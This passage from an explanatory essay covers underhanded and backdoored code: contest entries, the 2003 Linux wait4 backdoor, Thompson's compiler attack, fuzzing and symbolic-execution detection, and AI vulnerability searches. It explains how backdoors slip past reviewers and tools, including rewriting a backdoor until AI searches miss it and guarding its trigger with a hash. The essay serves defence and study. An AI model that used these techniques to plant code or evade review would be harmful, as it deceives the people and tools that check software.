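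Standard C already defines `float_t` in a system header, and on most machines it means a single-precision number, which takes 4 bytes. A C compiler normally translates each file separately, and the linker, which joins the results, matches functions by name without comparing their types. So `match.c` passes a list of 8-byte numbers, `spectral_contrast.c` reads it as a list of 4-byte numbers, and neither the compiler nor the linker reports an error.

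Suppose the spectrum has 1,000 counts. The list takes up 8,000 bytes, but the comparison reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it stops after 4,000 bytes and never reads the right half of the spectrum.

The left half is distorted because the comparison reads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. One of these is always zero, because the counts are whole numbers and Åkesson designed the smoothing to leave the less significant half of each processed number empty. The other keeps its sign but loses most of its size. An 8-byte number stores its exponent in 11 bits and a 4-byte number in 8, so the misreading cuts off the last three bits of the exponent. This divides the exponent by eight, which is roughly like taking an eighth root. A processed value of 40 becomes about 3.06 and a value of 4 becomes 2.25, so a peak that should have shrunk to a tenth of its height appears to have lost only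 about a quarter.

A cheating country can therefore leave a little plutonium in the warhead, enough to put small peaks in the correct places, and add another radioactive material whose peaks fall in the right-hand half of the spectrum. The added material satisfies the check on total radiation, but the comparison ignores it. Åkesson tested 1,000 crude forgeries, each 10% real material and 90% something else. A large share of them failed, but the country needs only one that works, and one that he shows in detail passes at any threshold up to 0.72.

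Craver chose the entry partly because its trigger is a physical object placed in front of the scanner, so the cheat never has to touch the computer. He also chose it because a reader who misses the confusion over `float_t` will find nothing odd in the rest of the code. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *Review of the 2014 Challenge*, a contestant that year had used a similar idea, with two files that used different spacing between the fields of a record.

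Ordinary testing would have made the program look better, because randomly chosen materials rarely have spectra with the shape needed to exploit the fault. Åkesson's documentation includes tests on 1,000 pairs of spectra from the same material and 1,000 pairs from different materials, and the results make 0.6 look like a sensible threshold.

Several simple checks would have exposed the fault. A reviewer could have checked whether every file includes the header that declares its functions. Adding the missing line to `spectral_contrast.c` would have stopped the program from compiling, because the two definitions of `float_t` conflict. The widely used compiler gcc has an optional warning, `-Wmissing-prototypes`, for functions defined without an earlier declaration. Another, `-Wconversion`, should flag the line that divides each 4-byte value by an 8-byte one. A tester could also have changed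 the last count in one spectrum and seen that the cosine stayed exactly the same. But a tool that looks for illegal memory access would have found nothing, because the comparison reads only part of the memory it is allowed to read.

### Faults with no confusion over types

John Meacham's winning entry in the 2008 Underhanded C Contest had to black out rectangles in an image without destroying what was there. Meacham chose a file format that stores the brightness of each pixel as ordinary decimal text. Inside the rectangle, his program replaces every digit with a zero, so 7 becomes 0 and 255 becomes 000. Any image viewer reads both as zero and shows solid black. But the file still records how many digits each number had, which separates very dark pixels from bright ones. On a scan of black text on white paper, that is probably enough to read the hidden words. The contest's *This year’s challenge*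 (2008) praises the code as simple, innocent, obvious and wrong.

This fault affects almost every image, so a tester does not have to guess a rare trigger. People miss it because they check a redaction by looking at the picture, and the image viewer does not show the evidence in the file. A reviewer could have tested for the fault by blacking out the same rectangle in two images that differed only inside it, then comparing the output files byte by byte. If the redaction is sound, the files are identical. A pair of inputs is the most natural way to demonstrate this fault, because the specification requires that the output not depend on the hidden pixels.

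Sam Blackburn's winning luggage program, described in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), depends on one missing comma. The program uses a table of swear words and polite replacements to clean up the clerk's comments. C joins two strings that have nothing between them, so the missing comma merges the replacement for "damn" with the next word in the table. The program then replaces four letters with nine characters, and the longer text can run past the end of the comment and overwrite a flag that marks the whole record as deleted. A clerk who types "damn" loses the passenger's bag and can plausibly claim to know nothing about it. Printing the table would have shown nine strings where the source code appears to list ten.

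### Wheeler's analysis of the techniques

David Wheeler, a computer scientist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that advises the government, wanted to know how well simple precautions work against such code. He could not obtain the full set of Underhanded C entries. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, therefore examined 40 programs from the earlier Obfuscated V Contest, including two of his own. Five techniques accounted for 25 of them:

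| Technique | Programs | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Misused macros, which make the compiler replace one piece of text with another before it reads the code | 9 | Allow macros only where nothing else will do, with names in capitals and parentheses around every parameter |
| Lookalike characters, such as l for 1 or O for 0 | 7 | Ban these letters as names |
| Reading or writing outside an array | 5 | Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access |
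| Working code laid out to look like a comment | 2 | Use syntax colouring, and reformat the code automatically |
| `=` (set a value) where `==` (compare two values) belongs | 2 | Turn on compiler warnings |

Wheeler then checked all 40 programs against these five countermeasures. At least one of them exposed the fault in 30 programs, or 75%. Warnings from gcc alone pointed to the fault in 15. gcc should also have warned about misleading indentation in a 31st program, but a bug in gcc prevented it. Wheeler judged that six of the other nine would make a human reviewer suspicious anyway, leaving three that would have got past both the countermeasures and an initial review. One of those three checks whether a vote is "n" or "n", when the second should be "N".

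The contest's organisers scored each program out of 10, favouring those that looked most correct. The countermeasures caught seven of the eight programs that scored 6 or more. The highest-scoring program, by Michal Zalewski, secretly gave a tenth of the votes to George W. Bush. It used a macro containing a variable with the same name as one outside it, so a line that seemed to add to one candidate's total added to another's. Wheeler thought this especially sneaky, but gcc's warning for reused names pointed to the fault. In this small sample, the programs that best fooled people were no harder for the tools to catch.

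Reading the code, by contrast, went badly even for people who knew there was something to find. Wheeler found that the organisers' explanations of four programs were wrong or incomplete. They had described how one of the four cheated, but the published code contained no fault, so he left it out of the 40. He found the tricks easier to spot with practice, though he was working through the programs roughly from hardest to easiest.

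The 75% is probably too high as a forecast. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the countermeasures after studying the programs. He also lacked the time to run AddressSanitizer on every program, so he worked out what it would report. The 2004 entrants, moreover, were trying to fool judges who read the code. Later contestants took more care, and the Underhanded C Contest's *This year's challenge* (2007) reports that every entry it lists got past compiler warnings.

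The five countermeasures have mixed success against the Underhanded C winners above. They would do nothing against Meacham's redaction, which is ordinary C. They might well miss Blackburn's comma too, because AddressSanitizer does not normally detect an overflow from one field of a record into the next. Åkesson's detector contains no suspicious macro, lookalike letter or illegal memory access, but Wheeler did turn on gcc's `-Wconversion` warning.

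The rule about parentheses would have caught an earlier entry of Åkesson's, which came third in 2008. That program used a macro to work out how many bytes each pixel needs:

```
#define BYTESPERPIXEL(fits8bits) (3 << (!fits8bits))
```

The macro should give 3 for an ordinary image and 6 for one with finer shades. Most of the program passes it the test `256 > max`, but the line that writes the output passes `max < 256`, which means the same thing. Because the macro has no parentheses around its parameter, its `!` ("not") applies only to the first value in the test. In C, `!` turns any nonzero number into zero. For an ordinary image, where `max` is 255, the first test becomes `0 > 255` and the macro gives 3, but the second becomes `0 < 256` and the macro gives 6. The program therefore writes twice as much data as it should, and the surplus is the original image, which sat next to the redacted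 copy in memory.

Wheeler lists 15 countermeasures, some of which change the language or the way people write it. In Java, most uses of `=` in place of `==` do not compile. The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, used a contest like Craver's to find weaknesses and then added warnings. Automatic formatting helps against misleading layout, and by one survey 70% of Go code already followed the standard formatter's style. Syntax colouring is less effective. Wheeler describes a Python program that exploits `//`, which begins a comment in many languages but means division in Python. He opened it in an editor that coloured the code correctly and did not notice the difference.

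### The Linux kernel attempt of 2003

Somebody tried an underhanded fault on a real target in November 2003. The developers of Linux kept the master copy of its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system called BitKeeper. A second copy, in a system called CVS, served people who disliked BitKeeper. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), an intruder apparently broke into the CVS server and added two lines to `wait4`, a function that a program calls to wait for something to happen:

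```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

At a glance, this code looks as if it returns an error when the root user, whose user ID is 0, calls `wait4` with a particular pair of options. But the second comparison has only one equals sign, so it sets the caller's user ID to 0, giving any program that uses those options root's power to do anything on the machine. In C, an assignment also has a value, in this case 0, which counts as false. The condition therefore fails, the error line never runs and the function continues normally. The documentation ruled out this pair of options, so legitimate programs had no reason to use it.

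The warning that caught both of the `=` programs in Wheeler's sample would have missed the planted line. gcc does not give this warning when an assignment in a condition has an extra pair of parentheses, because programmers use them to mark the assignment as deliberate. Szepe (2003) pointed out on the kernel's mailing list that the planted line had them. They are weak evidence that whoever wrote it was trying to avoid the warning, since the line would not have compiled without them. A stricter rule banning all assignments inside conditions would have caught it.

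The developers found the change through its history, and only afterwards by reading the code. Every change in the master copy had a pointer to a record of its approval, and Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed that one change in the CVS copy had none. After another developer, Chad Kitching, explained what the lines did, McVoy (2003) agreed that they looked like a backdoor and admitted that he had missed the single equals sign. Kitching had also noticed that the next line of the function overwrote the error code, so the two lines would have achieved nothing even with `==`. A reviewer who did not spot the missing character could still have asked why anyone would add the lines.

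### A backdoor that is not in the source code

All these faults are visible in the source code to somebody who looks in the right place. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described one that is not in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A computer doesn't run source code directly. A compiler first translates it into machine code, and the compiler is itself a program that somebody had to compile. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

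1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the source of a C compiler. One recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker. The other recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the result.
2. The attacker compiles this source with an honest compiler, which produces a compromised compiler in machine code, and installs it as the official one.
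3. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

From then on, anyone who uses the official compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another compromised compiler, which puts the backdoor into every login program it compiles. A reviewer could read every line of the compiler's source and the login program's source and find nothing wrong. Anyone who learns the secret password can still use it to demonstrate the backdoor. Both pieces of malicious code also remain in the compiler's machine code, which an expert could examine, but it is far longer and harder to read than the source.

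Wheeler developed an answer to this attack and proved that it works, under stated assumptions, in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, the reviewer has the suspect compiler in machine code, the source it supposedly came from, and a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler, and confirm that the result is an exact copy of the suspect compiler. This shows that the process is repeatable.
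2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler, which may be called A. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the unrelated compiler translates programs in its own way. But A should behave as the source prescribes.
3. Compile the source once more, this time with A. Call the result B.
4. Compare B with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect was faithfully compiled from the source, it and A both do what the source prescribes, so they must produce identical output from identical input. The suspect compiled the source into a copy of itself, so B, which A compiles from the same source, must match the suspect. If the suspect contains Thompson's additions, A lacks them because the unrelated compiler had no instructions to insert them. B will then lack them too, and it won't match the suspect.

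The unrelated compiler can be slow, or even have a backdoor of its own, as long as it translates this particular source correctly. The compilers must also give the same output every time, so a compiler that stamps the date into its output would cause a false alarm. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the full-sized gcc and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

A match proves only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If the compiler's source contains an underhanded fault, faithfully compiled machine code will contain it too, and the reviewer still has to read the source to find it.

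### Why a tool can succeed where a reader fails

The winning programs by Åkesson, Meacham and Blackburn are all under a hundred lines long, and none of them encrypts or scrambles anything. A computer can establish in well under a second that two files disagree about the size of `float_t`, or that a condition contains an assignment. A person could also check these things if they thought to, but there are hundreds of such details in a few dozen lines of C, and nobody checks them all. Underhanded code relies on the limits of the reader's attention, which don't guarantee that finding the fault will take long. Cryptographic triggers can come much closer to guaranteeing that.

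Tools can run into the same limit if they raise too many alarms. Wheeler cites Les Hatton's analysis of MISRA C, a set of motor-industry rules for safer C code. Hatton found that far too few of the flagged violations were real faults. A warning about the division in Åkesson's program is little help if it appears among 500 warnings about harmless divisions. AI reviewers could sort through such a list without getting tired, though they also make mistakes.

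An attacker can also run the tools before handing over the code, and rewrite it until they report nothing. Wheeler accepts this, and suggests keeping the details of some checks secret. He argues that countermeasures need not be perfect, because an attacker already has to write code that does one particular wrong thing while appearing to do the right one, and each extra check makes that harder. This seems right for faults that depend on quirks of the language, but less convincing for a program like Meacham's, which breaks no rule of good C. To expose that fault, somebody has to realise that a redacted file should not depend on the content it hides, and then run the program to see whether it does.

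## Searching for the trigger by running and analysing the program

Meacham's redaction program fails on almost any image, so a tester who knows what to compare can expose it in two runs. Most backdoors act on far fewer inputs. If a fraction ε of all inputs triggers the fault, one random test misses it with probability 1 − ε, and N independent tests all miss it with probability

> (1 − ε)ᴺ

When ε is small, this is close to e raised to the power −εN, which falls to 5% once εN reaches 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/ε random tests for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger. On a computer that runs the program a billion times a second, that works out as follows:

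| Fault | Fraction of inputs (ε) | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access check that compares only the lower 32 bits | 1 in 430,000 | 1.3 million | About a millisecond |
| One trigger among 2³² inputs | 1 in 4.3 billion | 13 billion | 13 seconds |
| One trigger among 2⁶⁴ inputs | 1 in 18 quintillion | 55 quintillion | 1,750 years |

Random tests sometimes repeat a value. Testing the values in order avoids this and, at a billion runs a second, covers all 2³² values in about four seconds and all 2⁶⁴ in about 585 years. That speed is optimistic. If each run takes a millisecond, testing all 2³² values takes about 50 days.

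The formula also shows that passing every test proves little. If N random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below 3/N. After a trillion clean runs of the access check, up to about 55 million of the 2⁶⁴ request numbers could still be triggers. A low ε is reassuring for an accidental fault, because customers will rarely send a bad input by chance, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who sends the trigger every time.

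### Fuzzers that learn from each run

Fuzzers do much better than random guessing when they can monitor what happens inside the program. AFL++, one of the most widely used, records which branches of the program each run takes. As Kokkonis and colleagues describe it, AFL++ starts from a few sample inputs and makes small random changes to them. If a changed input reaches a little-explored part of the program, AFL++ keeps it and changes it further.

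Suppose the access check is written in C and compares all eight bytes of the request number with the trigger at once. A number with seven correct bytes takes the same branch as a number with none, so it reaches no new code and AFL++ does not keep it. Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The trigger's first byte is 101. A fuzzer that varies this byte hits 101 within 256 tries, the program moves on to the next byte, and AFL++ keeps the input because it reached new code. The next byte, 112, takes at most 256 more tries. All eight bytes take at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries, because the tries for each byte are added rather than multiplied.

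Few programmers would write the comparison that way, but a tester can have the compiler rewrite it. A programmer nicknamed laf-intel published a tool for this in August 2016, in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. AFL++ now includes a version, described in its *laf-intel instrumentation* documentation, which the tester has to switch on. According to a copy of that documentation, it splits every comparison up to 64 bits wide, which is just enough for the access check. In practice, the search would take more than 2,048 runs because the fuzzer also tries changes that don't help.

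An even quicker method is to take the trigger value from the comparison that checks for it. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) explains how the fuzzer RedQueen introduced this method and AFL++ adopted it. The fuzzer records the two values in each comparison. If one of them also appears in the input, the fuzzer replaces it there with the other. If the access check were run on the number 5, the fuzzer would record a comparison between 5 and 7309441825560913274. It would then replace the 5 in the input with the long number, and the next run would trigger the backdoor.

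These methods require a copy of the program but not its source code, because AFL++ can run a compiled program in an emulator and track which branches it takes. Someone who can only send requests to the company's server would still have to do the 585-year search.

A backdoor usually doesn't crash the program, so the fuzzer also needs another way to detect it. ROSA, which Kokkonis and colleagues built on AFL++, pairs each new input with an earlier one that should have a similar effect, then compares the program's requests to the operating system in the two runs. In the sudo example, a wrong password that launches a command stands out from wrong passwords that only produce an error message.

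Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on seven authentic backdoors and ten they made themselves, with ten eight-hour runs for each. ROSA found all 17 and left about seven suspicious behaviours for a person to check. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average to find the backdoor. ROSA never found the backdoor in a Belkin router with the standard starting inputs, but found it in seven runs out of ten once the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. In every failed run, AFL++ had never tried the trigger.

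ROSA's comparison relies on the backdoor changing the requests the program makes to the operating system. A payroll program that overpays one employee may make the same requests as usual, with a different number in one of them, and ROSA would probably miss the overpayment. To catch it, a tester would need a way to calculate the correct pay.

### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and solves for values that lead the program down a given path. When the analysis reaches the first line of the access check, it splits into two cases, one where n equals 7309441825560913274 and one where it doesn't. It records the condition for each case and passes it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. For the first case, the solver returns the trigger immediately. If the program had multiplied n by 3 and added 5 before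 comparing, copying the constant into the input would fail, but a solver could undo the arithmetic.

The number of cases soon becomes a problem. If the register lookup compares n with each of the ten thousand approved numbers in turn, there are another ten thousand branches to analyse. That is still manageable, because each match ends the search. But if a program makes 64 independent yes-or-no decisions about its input and carries on after each, it has 2⁶⁴ possible paths. Researchers call this path explosion. Loops make it worse when the input determines how many times they run. Tools can follow only some of the paths, and may never reach the one with the backdoor.

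The solver can also get stuck on a single path. Its task is a form of satisfiability, so it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly, and it usually makes no progress on a path that goes through a cryptographic hash.

Hybrid tools explore the program with a fuzzer and use symbolic execution at the branches where the fuzzer gets stuck. The solver then works with the conditions along one actual run, so the tool avoids many of the paths that a purely symbolic analysis would have to consider.

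### Sequences, dates and surroundings

A backdoor's trigger can also be a sequence rather than a single number. Suppose the server grants any request that follows five particular 16-bit codes, sent in the right order. If the program has a separate branch for each correct code, a fuzzer can find them one at a time, in at most 5 × 65,536 = 327,680 tries. If the program combines the five codes into one stored value and checks it only at the end, a fuzzer that gets no feedback from the stored value has 2⁸⁰ possible sequences to search, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

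A solver might still undo the combining step if it is simple. But the analysis has to follow the program through all five requests, and if each request can take 100 paths, the sequence can take ten billion. Testers often restart the program before each test to make results repeatable, and in that case they will never trigger this backdoor.

A fuzzer that varies the request but not the clock will miss a backdoor that waits for a certain day. There are only about 3,650 possible dates in a decade, and both fuzzing and symbolic execution can handle them easily once the tester treats the clock as an input. The same applies to the machine's name, the user's language settings or the presence of a certain file. Nobody can vary everything around a program, but a tester can list the places where it reads outside information and vary those.

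### The LAVA experiment

For a long time nobody could say what share of faults these tools missed, because nobody knew how many faults a real program contained. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, got around this by planting faults with known triggers. Their system does this automatically:

1. It runs a real program on a sample input and tracks where each byte of the input goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them does not affect the program's route.
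2. It finds a later point in the run, such as a call to a function, where a wrong value could make the program read or write outside its memory.
3. It adds code that carries the unused bytes to that point and corrupts the call if they match a fixed four-byte number.

In one example, the researchers altered `file`, a Unix tool that identifies file types, to malfunction on any file beginning with the letters "lava". After planting each fault, the system recompiled the program and ran it on an altered input to confirm the crash, so every confirmed fault came with an input known to trigger it.

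Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried two well-known tools on these faults without naming them. One was a fuzzer guided by coverage and the other used symbolic execution. In the first trial, each tool had five hours on each of 69 faulty copies of `file`. In 59 of them, the fault responded to a range of four-byte values, and the researchers varied the size of the range. The third column of the table gives the testing bound for somebody who varies only the right four bytes:

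| Triggering values, out of 2³² | Copies | Random tests for a 95% chance | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 billion | 0% | 8% |
| 2⁷ | 10 | 100 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2¹⁴ | 11 | 790,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2²¹ | 14 | 6,100 | 79% | 21% |
| 2²⁸ | 12 | About 50 | 75% | 0% |

The fuzzer's results follow the bound closely. It found most of the faults that needed a few thousand random tests or fewer, and none that needed 100 million. Symbolic execution shows no such trend, because a solver finds a single value about as easily as one from a wide range. The success of symbolic execution depended on how deep into the program the analysis got.

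The second trial used LAVA-M, a collection of four small Unix programs with 2,265 planted faults, each triggered by a single four-byte value. With five hours per program, the fuzzer found 16 faults and symbolic execution found 27. Two faults were found by both, so the combined total was 41, or less than 2%. This percentage is low largely because of the program `who`, which contained 2,136 of the faults. Many of these shared a point of attack, and the symbolic tool could find only one fault at each. In the other three programs, the two tools found 23 of 129 faults, or 18%. In `md5sum`, which computes a hash, the symbolic tool never got past the first use of the hash function.

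These results went out of date within about three years. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had pointed out that a fuzzer could guess a trigger piece by piece if the program compared one byte at a time, and in the same year laf-intel released the tool that rewrites comparisons this way. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that each LAVA-M fault compares one constant with one value from the input, the case RedQueen's copying was designed for.

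In 2019, *SAVIOR* reported that three hybrid tools triggered every planted fault that their symbolic part encountered. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) cites an experiment in which techniques that followed a simple pattern found all the LAVA-M faults. The tools had become good at finding the one kind of trigger used in this unchanged set of faults. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) adds that the planted faults were unlike real vulnerabilities, so finding all of them is weak evidence of how well a tool will do elsewhere.

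### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, a competition to develop systems that use language models to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source programs.

According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers wrote most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand. They modelled them on old vulnerabilities but made them new, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing. A repair earned more points than a proof because it helps the program's developers more.

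DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put the count at 25. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found another 83 in a follow-up programme that paid them to search important software.

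DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per successful task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. Every accepted proof, repair, assessment of a bug report or bundle of these counts as a success, so several teams could succeed on the same vulnerability. Dividing total spending by the 54 distinct vulnerabilities gives about $6,600 each, including the repairs.

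To measure how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on each entry point that led to a planted vulnerability. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours per entry point, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competitors found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and neither found the remaining seven.

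Many of the 22 cases had triggers that random changes rarely produce, such as a valid spreadsheet with a particular structure or text that the program first decompresses. A language model can read the code that checks the format and write an input that passes. However, in 15 of the cases, the organisers had told the systems which recent change to the program to examine.

At least four of the planted vulnerabilities were explicit backdoors. Three of them contained a "flag" string that marked them as part of a puzzle, a clue that a real attacker would not leave. The teams' systems found at least two backdoors that the fuzzer had missed, including one that could be reached only when a mathematical condition was met.

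Two of the seven vulnerabilities that nobody found required the input to go through transformations such as encryption. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the language models' repeated calculation mistakes and recommend giving the models tools to check their work. This suggests that the triggers could be computed and that the only difficulty was doing the arithmetic correctly.

Some failures had more to do with engineering. One planted fault crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each proof with a single run threw away valid proofs. Another program kept hanging on an easily triggered fault, which prevented the systems from reaching deeper faults.

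The contest also asked teams to judge 13 bug reports, five of which were false. Three teams relied mainly on matching each report to a proof they had already found, which could confirm a true report but not reject a false one. Two of these teams made no mistakes on the reports they answered, though one of them answered only a single report. The third wrongly confirmed two false reports by matching them to proofs of something else. Teams that used a language model to judge the reports could answer all 13. One of them got 10 right and another got 9.

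### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure in which researchers gave the model a program with its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test it, and either reported that it had found nothing or supplied an input that demonstrated the fault. The researchers ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial findings. They say this found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

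One of the faults was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The entries are 16-bit numbers, and 65,535 means the part doesn't belong to a slice yet. But FFmpeg counts slices with a 32-bit number, so a frame with 65,536 slices has one numbered 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

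Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the fault since 2010. A fuzzer that rewards new branches probably treated 1,000 slices the same as 2,000, so nothing guided it towards 65,536. Someone who notices that the code uses two sizes of number can work out the trigger directly.

An even older fault, in the operating system OpenBSD, lets a stranger crash a machine over the network. The crash requires a number in a packet to be below one limit and above another that is at least as high, which looks impossible. OpenBSD compares these 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. If the numbers are about 2³¹ apart, the subtraction overflows and the sign is wrong, so a single number can pass both tests.

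Carlini and colleagues found the 27-year-old fault in a batch of a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone who has the right packets can crash an unpatched machine without repeating the search.

In November 2026, OpenAI applied similar methods on a larger scale. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote a repair for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. Any of them could give an ordinary user of a machine greater powers over it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, reports that the agents built working attacks for all 948, at roughly $1,280 each, using a model that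 OpenAI had not released. The kernel's developers were already dealing with a large increase in such findings. In September, TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

These counts do not show what share of the faults a search finds, but a study by the security company Echo gives some idea. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo had three leading models search the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

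Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and their usual method works from the numbers seen once and twice. For three searches, it estimates the number of unseen issues as

> (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167

That would make about 290 issues in total, of which each model found about 48, or one in six. This rough estimate will be too low if some issues are much harder to find than others, and too high if many of the 100 were not real. Even so, it is hard to treat one model's clean report as evidence that a program has no faults.

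### Faults that nobody hid from the searcher

Most of these successes came with an automatic way to recognise a fault. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer confirms them reliably. When they sent 112 such findings from an earlier model to Firefox's developers, all 112 were real. An attack on Linux that gives an ordinary user root privileges is just as easy to recognise. The backdoor in the access check causes neither a crash nor a memory error, so a model searching for it would have to compare the check's answers with the specification.

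A benchmark's designers also have reasons to keep its faults findable. A fault that no competitor can find does not help to rank them. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues required every fault to come with a triggering input, and the AI Cyber Challenge supplied ready-made entry points for testing. Zhang and colleagues found that the challenge's organisers had deliberately made most of the faults in two of the C programs, Wireshark and Shadowsocks, easy for fuzzers to find because they wanted to test repairs there. Designers also have to publish or at least finalise their faults, after which toolmakers can adapt to them, as they did with LAVA-M.

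Nobody was trying to hide the old accidental faults in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, but they were still hard to find. They had survived years of fuzzing and review, which had removed the easier faults around them. In this respect they resemble faults chosen to escape the tools of the time. Mythos Preview found them, which is good evidence that a new kind of search can find faults that older kinds missed.

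An author hiding a backdoor today can also test it against the new searches and rewrite it until they find nothing. Against a tool that finds 86% of planted faults, as the finalists did between them, this would take about seven drafts on average. If the tool always gives the same result on the same program, its success rate against that author then falls from 86% to zero. If its results vary between runs, a later search may catch a draft that the first one missed, so the author has to run many searches to be reasonably safe. The defender can also search with a model that the author does not have, and Echo's results suggest that different models find very different things.

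## Triggers that cryptography makes infeasible to find

An author who rewrites a backdoor until today's tools miss it has no protection against next year's tools. Cryptography can provide something closer to a guarantee. Suppose that the company has lengthened its request numbers to 128 bits, and that the access check now reads:

```
def allow(n):
    if sha256(n) == STORED:
        return True
    return n in approved
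```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. To plant this backdoor, the author picks a random 128-bit trigger, hashes it and writes the result elsewhere in the program as `STORED`. A reader can see every line of the program and what it does when the hashes match, but to find the trigger, the reader has to invert the hash. SHA-256 appears to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If guessing is the best method, a trillion computers, each trying a billion triggers a second, would need about 11 billion years to try every possible trigger.

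The trigger has to be long and random to be infeasible to find. A thousand computers, each testing a billion guesses per second, could try every 64-bit trigger in about seven months. If whoever wrote the backdoor chose a date or a colleague's name, one computer would find it almost immediately.

Search tools are no better than a human reader at finding the trigger. AFL++ can split a comparison into single bytes, which exposes a plain 64-bit number in about 2,000 tries. But when the program compares hashes, any change to the input scrambles the whole hash, so a fuzzer that has matched one byte loses that match while trying for the next. Matching one byte takes about 256 tries, two take 65,536 and three take 17 million. Copying the stored value into the input doesn't work either, because the program hashes whatever it receives. Symbolic execution passes the problem to a solver, which has to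 invert SHA-256.

The reader can't be sure that a trigger exists. If `STORED` were 256 random bits, almost certainly no 128-bit number would hash to it. The suspicious line would then never grant a request, and the program would meet its specification. Nobody knows a practical way to tell that harmless program from the backdoored one. A short proof of the fault exists only for the backdoored program, and only its author has that proof.

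This backdoor relies on the existence of one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A one-way function must be hard to invert on almost every problem that someone generates together with its answer. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved that any function has this property. Cryptographers trust particular functions because many people have tried to invert them and failed.

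### The Gauss payload

In 2012 the security company Kaspersky discovered Gauss, a spying program that had infected more than 2,500 of the computers Kaspersky monitored, most of them in the Middle East. One Gauss module contains an encrypted payload. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that the module tries to decrypt the payload with strings it finds on the infected machine, and runs the payload if it succeeds.

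The strings are pairs of folder names, taken from the machine's search path and from the folder that holds its installed programs. Gauss hashes each pair 10,000 times with MD5 and compares the result with a stored value. Only a machine with a particular program installed has the right pair, which also supplies the decryption key. An analyst who lacks the trigger therefore cannot read the payload, whereas a reader of the hash-guarded access check knows what its trigger does.

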